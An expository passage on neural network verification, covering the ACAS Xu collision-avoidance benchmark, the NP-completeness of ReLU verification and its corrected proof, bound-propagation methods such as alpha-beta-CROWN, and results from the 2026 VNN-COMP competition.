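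Larger regions took much longer. Property 7, which timed out on the only network it was tested on, covers every direction and heading, all distances up to 60,760 feet and the widest speed ranges in the set. The same pattern appears in tests of local robustness, which check whether the advice stays the same for all inputs within a distance δ of a given one. At one test point, the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and about four hours for δ = 0.1. Katz and colleagues also tried to prove a form of robustness over all inputs at once. This requires two copies of the network, which doubles the number of units, and it worked only on small networks.

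### The same benchmark in 2026

These run times are out of date. The ACAS Xu networks are still a standard benchmark, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the same ten properties. The organisers check the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. This gives 186 cases, each with a limit of 116 seconds. Three tools settled every case, including all five on which Reluplex had timed out, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples.

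PyRAT, one of the three, took between one and six seconds on each of the first 55 cases, whereas Reluplex had averaged more than two and a half hours per proof of property 1. Some of the difference comes from hardware, because the three tools could use graphics processors, but the methods have also changed. The leading tools now rely mainly on bound propagation, which encloses a network's possible outputs layer by layer, and they split a case only when the bounds are too loose. Splitting still matters here. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal competitor that searches for counterexamples and computes bounds but never splits, settled only 92 of the 186 cases.

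### Why this network could be checked

With only five inputs, a verifier can also cut the input box into smaller boxes instead of fixing units. More of the units keep the same sign within each smaller box. Halving all five input ranges gives 2⁵ = 32 boxes, while doing the same for a small colour image with 3,072 input values would give 2³⁰⁷². PyRAT's developers use input splitting for small problems and switch to splitting on units for larger networks. The ACAS Xu networks, with 300 units and about 13,000 parameters each, are also small enough for splitting on units.

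The specification was unusually easy to write because an engineer can define "near and approaching from the left" with a few distances, angles and speeds. The engineer can also compare any doubtful advice with the original table. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives a contrasting example, an image classifier that should recognise dogs. Verifying that it is correct would require a mathematical definition of the pictures that show a dog, and anyone who had such a definition would probably not need the network.

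Even so, the ten properties leave a lot out. Property 3 covers about 0.5% of the distance range and 2% of the possible directions. Its proof does not apply to an intruder 1,900 feet away. The properties also concern only one piece of advice at a time. Katz and colleagues left to future work the task of verifying that an aircraft following a series of advice avoids a collision.

### Real numbers and rounded numbers

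The proof that Reluplex is sound and complete assumes exact arithmetic on real numbers, but a deployed network rounds its numbers. The verifier also rounds if it uses floating-point numbers, which have limited precision.

Reluplex uses floating-point numbers because exact arithmetic would have made it at least ten times slower. The researchers measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 simplex steps, and if it exceeded one millionth, they recalculated the current equations from the original ones. They acknowledge that this increases confidence in the results but doesn't guarantee soundness.

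Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that such errors can produce false guarantees. They worked with image classifiers, not ACAS Xu, and used a complete verifier called MIPVerify. They darkened an image until the verifier only just certified that no small change could alter the network's answer, then used the verifier to find the permitted change that came closest to altering it. From there, they added random changes of less than a millionth to the pixels until the network, as actually executed, gave a different answer, which the verifier had ruled out. They tested five ways of running the same network on CPUs and GPUs, and each needed its own search because they rounded differently.

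In an ordinary network, rounding errors are tiny and can change the advice only where two scores are nearly equal. They are therefore much less likely to invalidate a proof that leaves a clear margin between the scores than one that barely succeeds. The margin gives little protection if the network comes from someone untrustworthy, who can choose weights that make rounding matter more, as in the deliberately misleading networks mentioned earlier.

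Counterexamples have the same weakness. The 2026 competition reruns each one in a fixed version of the software, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a borderline case could give a different result elsewhere. Jia and Rinard recommend that verifiers account for rounding in both their own calculations and the deployed network. Developers can instead use quantised networks, which store values at a small number of fixed levels and so avoid floating-point error.

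## The proof that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete

On the collision-avoidance networks, Reluplex often needed to split on only about 30 of the 300 ReLU units. Nobody can guarantee that so few splits will be enough for every network, because verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. The proof translates logic puzzles into small networks, so a fast verifier could also be used to solve the puzzles quickly.

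### The reachability problem

An instance of the reachability problem consists of a ReLU network and separate lists of linear constraints on its inputs and outputs. The question is whether some input that meets the input constraints produces an output that meets the output constraints. To verify a property, an engineer uses the output constraints to describe the bad outputs, as in the collision-avoidance checks, so the property holds exactly when the answer is "no".

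The class P contains the yes/no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class NP contains the yes/no problems whose "yes" answers have a short certificate, evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore yield one for every problem in NP, and P would equal NP. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

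### A short certificate

In their 2017 proof, Katz and colleagues used the bad input itself as the certificate for "yes", since anyone can run the network on it and check the output. Sälzer and Lange noticed a gap in this argument. An input is a list of real numbers, which may need any number of digits, and the proof gave no limit on their length.

Sälzer and Lange instead use the activation pattern as the certificate. It needs one bit per ReLU unit, so 300 bits are enough for a collision-avoidance network. Checking the certificate requires solving only the linear program for that pattern, which takes polynomial time.

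*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), a longer version of the work, also fills the gap in the original proof. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one with a polynomial number of digits, so any network with a bad input has one short enough to write down. The same approach works for every activation function made of finitely many straight pieces, because the certificate can record which piece each unit uses. It also works for constraints that contain "or" and "not".

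A "no" answer has no comparable certificate. Confirming that a property holds for every allowed input is coNP-complete, and unless NP equals coNP, some true properties have no short proof. A verifier can always report a counterexample as a single input, but a proof that none exists may have to cover an enormous number of cases.

### Turning a formula into a network

The other half of the proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula looks like this:

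(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c)

Each bracket is a clause with three terms, and each term is a variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Here, one such choice is to set *a* to true and the other two variables to false.

The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Small pieces of network, known as gadgets, carry out the logic:

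- "Not a" becomes 1 − a.
- A clause with terms p, q and r becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r). If all three terms are 0, the result is 1 − 1 = 0. If at least one is 1, the ReLU unit outputs 0 and the result is 1, however many terms are true.
- "And" becomes a sum. The output y adds up the clause results, and the output constraint requires y to equal the number of clauses.

In the example, the clauses become 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) and 1 − ReLU(a + b − c − 1), and y has to equal 2. Four of the eight possible assignments show how this works:

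| a | b | c | a or b or c | not a or not b or c | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The other four assignments also give 2. If every input had to be 0 or 1, the network could reach y = 2 exactly when the formula has a solution, and the proof would be finished.

### The flaw and its repair

Linear constraints can require an input to lie between 0 and 1, but they cannot restrict it to those two values. They also allow the fractions in between, which can satisfy formulas that no truth assignment satisfies.

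There are eight possible clauses on a, b and c, one for each way of negating the variables. A formula containing all eight has no solution, because every truth assignment makes exactly one of them false. But if a, b and c are all 1/2, every term is also 1/2, the terms of each clause add up to 1.5, and all eight clause gadgets output 1. The verifier would then return "yes" for an unsatisfiable formula.

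Katz and colleagues had anticipated this problem. For each input x, they added a gadget with a very small constant ε:

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)

They required the gadget's output to lie between 0 and ε, and claimed that this keeps x within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange gave x = 2ε as a counterexample. Both units then output 0, which the constraint allows, although x is too far from 0. The gadget's output stays between 0 and ε for every x from 0 to 1, so the constraint excludes none of these values. It therefore allows x = 1/2, and the network for the eight-clause formula still gives the wrong answer.

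Their repaired gadget is

ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2

and its output has to be exactly 0. The two ReLU terms add up to the distance between x and 1/2, so the gadget gives 0 when x is 0 or 1, −0.1 when x is 0.9 and −1/2 when x is 1/2. No other real number gives 0, so the input needs no constraints at all.

The finished network for the two-clause formula has eight ReLU units, two for each variable and one for each clause. Its output constraints require y = 2 and an output of zero from each of the three repaired gadgets. A formula with n variables and m clauses needs 2n + m units, and a program can build the network in polynomial time. A polynomial-time verifier would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

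The theorem was never in serious doubt, as Sälzer and Lange say. They note that an extended version of the 2017 work, published in 2021, repairs the gadget differently. That version still has no limit on the length of the certificate.

### Hardness in very simple networks

One might hope that only elaborate networks are hard to verify, but a single hidden layer and a single output are enough. For the two-clause formula, Sälzer and Lange's construction gives

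y = |a − 1/2| + |b − 1/2| + |c − 1/2| − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) − ReLU(a + b − c − 1)

where each absolute value is the sum of two ReLU units. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1, the absolute values add up to at most 3/2, and they reach 3/2 only when every input is 0 or 1. The last two terms subtract 1 for each false clause. The output can therefore reach 3/2 only if the formula has a solution.

The problem remains NP-complete even when the weights and biases can take only three values: zero, one fixed positive number and one fixed negative number. Limiting weights to a few levels, as quantised networks do, therefore does not make verification fast in general.

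Verification remains hard when the input region is small. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that deciding whether a single output stays below a threshold is coNP-hard for a network with one hidden layer. The result holds for any input region that contains an open set, including a tiny box around one image. Shrinking the box makes a given network easier to check, but for any fixed box there are other networks whose units switch between active and inactive inside it.

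All these constructions use more units per layer as the formula grows. A network can instead have many layers with only a few units each. Networks with one unit per layer are easy to verify, since each computes a function that only rises or only falls and has few straight pieces. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem is already NP-complete with four units per layer, for networks with a single input between 0 and 1. The cases of two and three units are open.

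This network is too narrow to have a separate input for each variable, so the proof encodes the whole truth assignment as the digits of one base-4 fraction, with 1 for true and 3 for false. "True, false, false" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 + 3/64 = 31/64. A fraction that starts with 1 lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and one that starts with 3 lies between 3/4 and 1. When the network decodes the first digit, its output can change gradually across the gap between these ranges. Binary would not work because the leading bit jumps from 0 to 1 at 1/2, and a ReLU network can only compute continuous functions. The network reads the digits one at a time, so a longer formula makes it deeper but no wider.

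The problem with the 2017 gadget also arises here, because most numbers between 0 and 1 contain digits that the encoding does not use, and so encode no assignment. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, November 2026) shows that a continuous function that turns all of these numbers into valid codes must turn every number into the same code. The paper's network therefore detects invalid inputs. It simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and keeps four numbers from step to step. Two hold the machine's tape and internal state, one is working space, and the last is an error flag that increases when the network reads an invalid digit and never decreases. The output constraints accept only runs that end with the flag at zero.

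With this flag, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm prove that verification is NP-complete for networks with four units per layer, even when the input and output regions are boxes. An earlier construction used only three units per layer, but it worked only for inputs that were exact codes. Verification tools work with boxes because a condition such as "no pixel changes by more than a given amount" defines a box. For smooth activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid, exact verification is even harder to classify, but the same work shows that a version that tolerates small errors is NP-complete with six units per layer.

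### Networks with few inputs

The collision-avoidance networks had only five inputs, which made them easier to check. Having few inputs also helps in theory, but only to a limited extent.

A ReLU network is a linear function within any region of its input space where no unit switches on or off. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that lists all these regions and solves linear programs on each. With d inputs and h hidden layers of n units, there are at most about n^(hd) regions, so the running time is polynomial in n if d and h are fixed. For a collision-avoidance network with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units, the bound is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹. That is far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ conceivable activation patterns, but still far too many regions for a computer to list.

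A better algorithm would keep d out of the exponent of n. Its running time might be 2^d × n³, so that extra inputs multiply the time by a factor that does not depend on the network's size. Froese and colleagues show that such an algorithm is unlikely to exist, even for networks with one hidden layer. They start from the problem of deciding whether, in a graph whose nodes come in k colours, one can pick a node of each colour so that every two picked nodes share an edge. They translate this into a network with only k inputs, one per colour, whose values stand for the picked nodes. They number the nodes so that no two pairs have the same sum, so a unit can identify an edge from the sum of two inputs. With three colours, the network's highest possible output is 6 if a suitable choice exists and at most 5 otherwise.

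An algorithm of the desired kind for networks would therefore give one for the graph problem, and researchers widely believe none exists. Verification is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, and verifying deeper networks is hard for higher levels of the W hierarchy. Even with one input, the problem is NP-hard if the depth can grow, which fits the results on narrow networks.

Froese and colleagues also prove that it is NP-hard to approximate a network's maximum output within any constant factor. Unless P equals NP, every verifier that computes upper bounds in polynomial time, rather than exact answers, therefore gives very loose bounds on some networks.

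### Worst cases and ordinary ones

NP-completeness is a worst-case result. If P differs from NP, no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial time on every network, but one may still be fast on most of the networks that people train. The quick results on the collision-avoidance networks in the 2026 competition are therefore consistent with the theorem. Instances where simple bounds fix every unit in advance, for example, are easy at any size. The theorem also describes how running time grows with size, so it sets no minimum time for any particular network. Nor does it rule out fast incomplete verifiers, since they can return "unknown".

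The networks in the proof have carefully chosen weights that training is unlikely to produce. Perhaps they are hard to verify only because of those exact weights, and a little noise would make them easy. Similarly, the simplex method for linear programs can be very slow on specially built problems but is fast on average after small random changes to the numbers.

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that verification remains hard when random noise is added to a network's parameters. The proof uses formulas that are either fully satisfiable or can have at most 90% of their clauses true at once. Telling the two kinds apart is still NP-hard. Each formula corresponds to a network with one hidden layer, whose highest output is one third of the largest number of clauses that can be true at once. For a formula with 600 clauses, the highest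 output is either 200 or at most 180, and the verifier has to decide whether it exceeds 190.

Soltanalian then adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1/2,048 to every weight and bias. The total effect of the noise grows with the number of clauses, but so does the margin of 10, and the probability that the noise changes the correct answer is at most e⁻⁷⁵. A verifier that was fast on average for every noisy network would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for the original NP-hard problem, which most researchers consider impossible.

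This result shows that hardness does not always depend on exact coincidences in the weights. But an adversary still designs the starting network, so the result does not show that trained networks are typically hard to verify, and Soltanalian does not claim that it does. Experiments are still needed to determine how hard trained networks are to verify.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

If P differs from NP, 3-SAT takes more than polynomial time, but that assumption doesn't determine how much more. Many researchers used to assume the stronger Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on some formulas with n variables.

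OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes a polynomial number of steps multiplied by

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The exponent is n times a factor that slowly shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below cn for every constant c > 0. OpenAI also published a computer-checked proof of a slightly weaker bound. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that a simpler refutation appeared within about a month.

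The NP-completeness of verification does not depend on the exponential time hypothesis, because its proof needs only a short certificate and a polynomial-time translation from 3-SAT. The new algorithm still takes more than polynomial time, and Cook (2026) points out in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that whether P equals NP is still open.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does affect claims about exact running times. Froese and colleagues had concluded that listing all the linear regions is essentially the best possible method, because under the hypothesis the exponent of n must grow in proportion to the number of inputs. Listing regions may still be the best method, but that argument no longer supports it, and a much faster method for networks with few inputs is now easier to imagine. Their W[1]-hardness result is still valid. It also relies on an unproved assumption,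 which the hypothesis would have implied, but that assumption may be true even though the hypothesis is false.

Nothing has changed for practical verification so far. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm does nothing cleverer than try every assignment until a formula has 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store a formula that large. Older algorithms are much better at realistic sizes. Trying every assignment for 100 variables takes about 10³⁰ steps, while an algorithm that Monien and Speckenmeyer published in 1985 takes roughly 10²¹ multiplied by the length of the formula.

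## Image classifiers in the 2026 verification competition

Much of the evidence on how hard it is to verify trained networks comes from VNN-COMP, the annual competition that also includes the collision-avoidance networks. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved every property in a benchmark based on an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but failed to settle 77 of 200 problems about two tiny vision transformers.

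All the competing methods trade precision against scale. Rough bounds on a network's outputs are quick to compute but often too loose to prove anything, and tighter bounds take longer.

### A question about one image

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs with ten possible labels. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a network receives 3,072 numbers. Software usually scales them to between 0 and 1, so the smallest change a digital image can show is 1/255. A typical problem is to determine whether the network's label stays the same if all 3,072 values may rise or fall by up to 1/255 at once.

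These changes form a box that contains up to 3³⁰⁷² digital images, or about 10¹⁴⁶⁵. A verifier cannot run the network on each of them.

Verifiers usually look for a counterexample first. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that most favours a wrong label, and moves any value that leaves the box back to its edge. If the attack fails, the verifier tries to prove that the correct label scores higher than each of the other nine throughout the box.

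### Bounding a small network

To prove this, verifiers use abstract interpretation, which means running a computation on a description of a whole set of inputs instead of on one input. The result is an over-approximation of the possible outputs. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, illustrate one such method on a network with two inputs, a and b, and two ReLU units, u and v:

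u = max(0, a + b)

v = max(0, a − b)

y = u + v

Suppose a and b can each take any value from −1 to 1. Both units are then unstable, meaning each is on for some inputs and off for others. The output y is 2a when both units are on, a + b or a − b when only one is on, and 0 when neither is, so it always lies between 0 and 2. Suppose we want to prove that y stays below 2.5.

The simplest method uses intervals, storing a lower and an upper bound for each unit. Both a + b and a − b lie between −2 and 2, so u and v lie between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. This range is too loose to prove the property. For y to reach 4, a + b and a − b would both have to equal 2, but the first requires b = 1 and the second requires b = −1. Storing each unit's range separately loses this correlation. In a deep network, each layer adds up ranges that cannot all reach their limits together, so the error tends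 to grow. However, the method takes only about as much computation as running the network twice.

**Zonotopes.** A zonotope keeps the correlation by writing every value as a formula in shared variables, each of which lies between −1 and 1. It represents sums such as a + b exactly, but it has to approximate an unstable ReLU. If s is a unit's input and lies between −2 and 2, then max(0, s) lies between s/2 and s/2 + 1. The zonotope uses the middle of this band and adds a new variable for the error:

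u = (a + b)/2 + 1/2 + e/2

v = (a − b)/2 + 1/2 + f/2

y = a + 1 + e/2 + f/2

The variable b cancels out, and y lies between −1 and 3. The upper bound is tighter than with intervals, but the lower bound is looser, because the band includes negative values that a ReLU never produces. Every unstable unit also adds a variable, so the formulas get longer in deeper layers. *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (Ladner and Althoff, 2023) explains how the same steps work for smooth functions such as the sigmoid, by fitting a straight line to the function and bounding how far the function strays from it.

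**Linear relaxation.** In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) show that zonotope methods belong to the same family as CROWN and DeepPoly, two widely used verifiers. All of them enclose each ReLU between straight lines. The zonotope's two lines have to be parallel, while CROWN and DeepPoly can choose the lower line separately. With 0 as the lower line and s/2 + 1 as the upper one, substituting the lines into the output gives

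0 ≤ y ≤ (a + b)/2 + 1 + (a − b)/2 + 1 = a + 2

so y lies between 0 and 3. In a deeper network, the verifier starts at the output and substitutes layer by layer until only the inputs remain. But the lines for each unit depend on the range of that unit's input, so the verifier first has to bound all the units in earlier layers. In a large network there may be millions of them.

| Method | Range for y |
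|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 to 4 |
| Zonotopes | −1 to 3 |
| Linear relaxation | 0 to 3 |
| True range | 0 to 2 |

None of the three methods can prove that y stays below 2.5.

### What α,β-CROWN adds

α,β-CROWN starts from linear relaxation and adds three techniques, all of which can be shown on the same network.

The α stands for adjustable slopes. The lower line can have any slope from 0 to 1 and stay below the ReLU. Suppose the property to prove is y ≥ a, which is true. A slope of 0 gives y ≥ 0, which is too weak when a is positive, and a slope of 1 gives y ≥ 2a, which is too weak when a is negative. A slope of 1/2 gives y ≥ (a + b)/2 + (a − b)/2 = a, which proves the property. In a real network, α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes of all the unstable units step by step, always in the direction that most improves the bound. Every permitted slope gives a sound bound, so the search can stop at any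 point. Each adjustment requires an extra pass through the network.

Some properties still need branch and bound, which splits a question that the bounds cannot settle and then bounds each part. To prove that y stays below 2.5, a verifier can split on u:

- If u is off, y equals v, which is at most (a − b)/2 + 1, and therefore at most 2.
- If u is on, the bound on y is still 3, so the verifier also splits on v. With v off, y = a + b. With v on, y = 2a. Both are at most 2.

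This proves the property with three cases instead of the four activation patterns that plain case splitting would check. The saving can be far greater in larger networks, but a network with n unstable units still requires 2ⁿ cases at worst. Graphics processors help because they can compute bounds for many cases at once.

The β values tighten the bounds in each case. When both units are off, y = 0, so proving y ≥ a means proving a ≤ 0. The split gives a + b ≤ 0 and a − b ≤ 0, but ordinary bound propagation does not fully use these inequalities and still allows a = 1. Adding half of each gives a ≤ 0. The multipliers, here 1/2 and 1/2, are the β values, which the verifier adjusts in the same way as the slopes. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and Xu, 2021) introduced this technique and was up to a thousand times faster than earlier verifiers, which solved a linear program for each case.

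Cutting planes are extra inequalities that hold for every real behaviour but rule out some impossible ones. In the small network, u + v ≤ a + 1 holds for every input, and adding it lowers the bound on y from 3 to 2 without splitting. α,β-CROWN can also derive cuts from cases it has already settled. For example, if it has ruled out every violation in which two units are both on, it can exclude that combination in the remaining cases. Useful cuts take time to find, and each one adds computation to later bounds.

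For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can instead pass the problem and its own bounds to an exact optimiser. The tool also changes from year to year. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes its developers' account of a new step that discards the parts of a case where no violation is possible. This step cut the running time by more than half on one set of control problems.

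### The convex relaxation barrier

Better slopes can tighten the bound only up to a limit. For a single ReLU with input s, the tightest convex enclosure is a triangle bounded by the lines 0, s and the upper line. A method that uses a separate convex enclosure for each ReLU can do no better than using every triangle in full, which still gives an upper bound of 3 on the small network.

Salman and colleagues called this limit a barrier and proved that it also applies to a family of methods that work on the problem's mathematical dual. They then used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the best possible bounds of this kind for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The largest pixel change that these bounds could prove harmless for each image was only slightly larger than what a fast method from 2018 had already proved. The smallest harmful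 change that PGD found was consistently 1.5 to 5 times larger than the largest change proved harmless, and the true limit lies between the two. Solving this relaxation better would therefore have closed little of the gap.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the barrier while still handling one unit at a time. It relates each unit to its separate inputs, not only to their sum. In the small network, a is at most 1, so u ≤ 1 + b and v ≤ 1 − b. Adding these gives y ≤ 2, the exact answer. The triangle cannot give these inequalities because it relates u only to a + b.

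Other methods relax several units together, which can produce a cut such as u + v ≤ a + 1. But Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that even the best relaxation of a whole layer can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount. In one of their examples, the first layer's two outputs can be (2, 0) or (0, 2) but never (1, 1). A convex region that contains the first two points must also contain their midpoint, (1, 1). The rest of the network adds the two outputs' distances from 1. The true minimum of this sum is 1, but the relaxation has to allow 0 because it includes (1, 1).

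Dividing the inputs into suitable convex pieces makes these relaxations exact, so some form of splitting remains useful. More precise relaxations can also be slow. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) uses both curved and straight constraints. Its verifier proved robustness for slightly more CIFAR-10 images on average than α,β-CROWN, but took about 305 seconds per image versus 120.

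### Rules and results

Each competition problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The main track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks, which are sets of related problems. The people who proposed each benchmark set its time limits. Across the benchmarks, these ranged from 20 seconds per problem for a text classifier to an average of 20 minutes for the largest image classifier. The organisers ran all the tools on cloud machines of equal cost.

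A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, an incorrect answer lost 150, and "unknown" or a timeout scored nothing. The organisers then scaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100. A benchmark with 12 problems therefore counted as much as one with 1,080.

| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
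| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
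| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

Almost a third of the problems came from the text benchmark, whose networks are small. Excluding that benchmark, α,β-CROWN settled 2,084 of 2,293 problems, which lowers its rate from 94% to 91%.

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months by having Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write it. Vibecheck combines techniques from several earlier verifiers, including zonotopes, adjustable slopes, and branch and bound on graphics processors. It gave no incorrect answers and settled only 56 fewer problems than α,β-CROWN, which draws on years of research.

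One benchmark turns random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables into networks, much as the NP-completeness proof does. Four tools settled all 100 of its problems. The construction can produce very hard problems, but modern solvers easily solve random formulas of this size.

### Incorrect answers

Agate gave most of the incorrect answers. Its developer reports that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid. NeuralSAT gave 86 of its 94 incorrect answers on the text benchmark. α,β-CROWN made its only mistake on SoundnessBench, whose designers hid counterexamples that attacks have trouble finding. It settled 59 of the 60 problems there, compared with 53 for Vibecheck, but the penalty for its one error put Vibecheck first.

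The table can only include detected errors, and a false claim that a property holds is detected only if the organisers know the answer in advance or another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox, for instance, samples a network's outputs and searches for extreme values. If it finds no violation, it may report that the property holds. Its developer acknowledges that such results are unsound, but the competition still credited it with 204 proofs.

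The vision transformer results raise a similar doubt. ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123. The benchmark's designers had removed images for which PGD found a counterexample, so few false claims would be detected, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT also made ten errors on other benchmarks. Its vision transformer answers may all be right, but the competition provides little evidence that they are. In the long term, the organisers plan to require proofs that another program can check.

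### Parameters and difficulty

The next table shows how α,β-CROWN did on five image benchmarks. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet resemble CIFAR-10 but have 100 and 200 labels.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 20 minutes (average) | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
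| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |

VGGNet16, a well-known classifier for full-size photographs, was the largest network and the easiest for the winner. Its 18 properties allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 colour values. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty because a verifier can treat every stable unit exactly, and a small change to one pixel may leave most units stable, however large the network is.

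The vision transformers are nearly 2,000 times smaller but harder to bound. A transformer weights each part of an image by multiplying and normalising values that all depend on the pixels. Straight lines enclose these operations less tightly than they enclose a ReLU. To make the problems feasible, the designers used only two or three layers and replaced a standard component with a simpler one. The two networks classify about 60% and 62% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. A later section covers the further problems that much larger language transformers bring.

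The traffic-sign networks round their internal values to −1 or 1, which saves memory and energy. No tool proved any of the 45 properties for these networks, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of them.

Another way to scale up is to shrink the network before verifying it. This is a form of abstraction, one of the classical remedies for state explosion. Ladner and Althoff merge units whose outputs stay close to the same value, as often happens with units that process neighbouring pixels. They replace the merged units with a constant and add the largest possible error to the next layer, so a proof for the smaller network also holds for the original.

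### How the problems were selected

The designers of the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks removed every image that basic CROWN could verify, to make the competition harder. As a result, SuperSimple, the minimal tool that never splits, proved nothing on either benchmark, though it found 33 and 35 counterexamples. The designers also removed most images with known counterexamples. Because of this selection, the share of problems that a tool settles does not measure the share of images on which a network is robust.

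A benchmark by Konstantin Kaulen shows how much the choice of problems affects a verifier's results. Kaulen trained six image classifiers and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It settled 95% of the 60,000 problems and timed out on 5%. For the competition, Kaulen chose 60 of these problems and deliberately included many slow ones, 18 of which had timed out. α,β-CROWN settled 63% of the 60.

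The tools' developers also help choose the problems. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks in the main track, including CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the vision transformers. A benchmark enters the main track only if at least half of the participants vote for it, which favours problems that existing tools can at least attempt.

### Training networks to be verifiable

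Many of the image classifiers in the competition were also trained in a way that makes them easier to verify. In a common version, the training program computes interval bounds for a small box around each training image. It then adjusts the weights so that the correct label scores highest even in the worst case those bounds allow. This tends to leave fewer unstable units, so the verifier has fewer cases to check.

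Such training can greatly change the results. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) compares two networks for handwritten digits, using the same verifier and the same permitted pixel change. The verifier, which relies on linear programs, proved robustness for 88% of images on the network whose training suited it and 42% on the other. PGD attacks succeeded on about a tenth of the images for each network. Much of the difference therefore probably reflects how well the verifier suited each network rather than how robust the network was.

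The price is accuracy. Networks trained only for accuracy classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Kaulen's networks, trained for verifiability, do worse:

| Images and permitted change | Network | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
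| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

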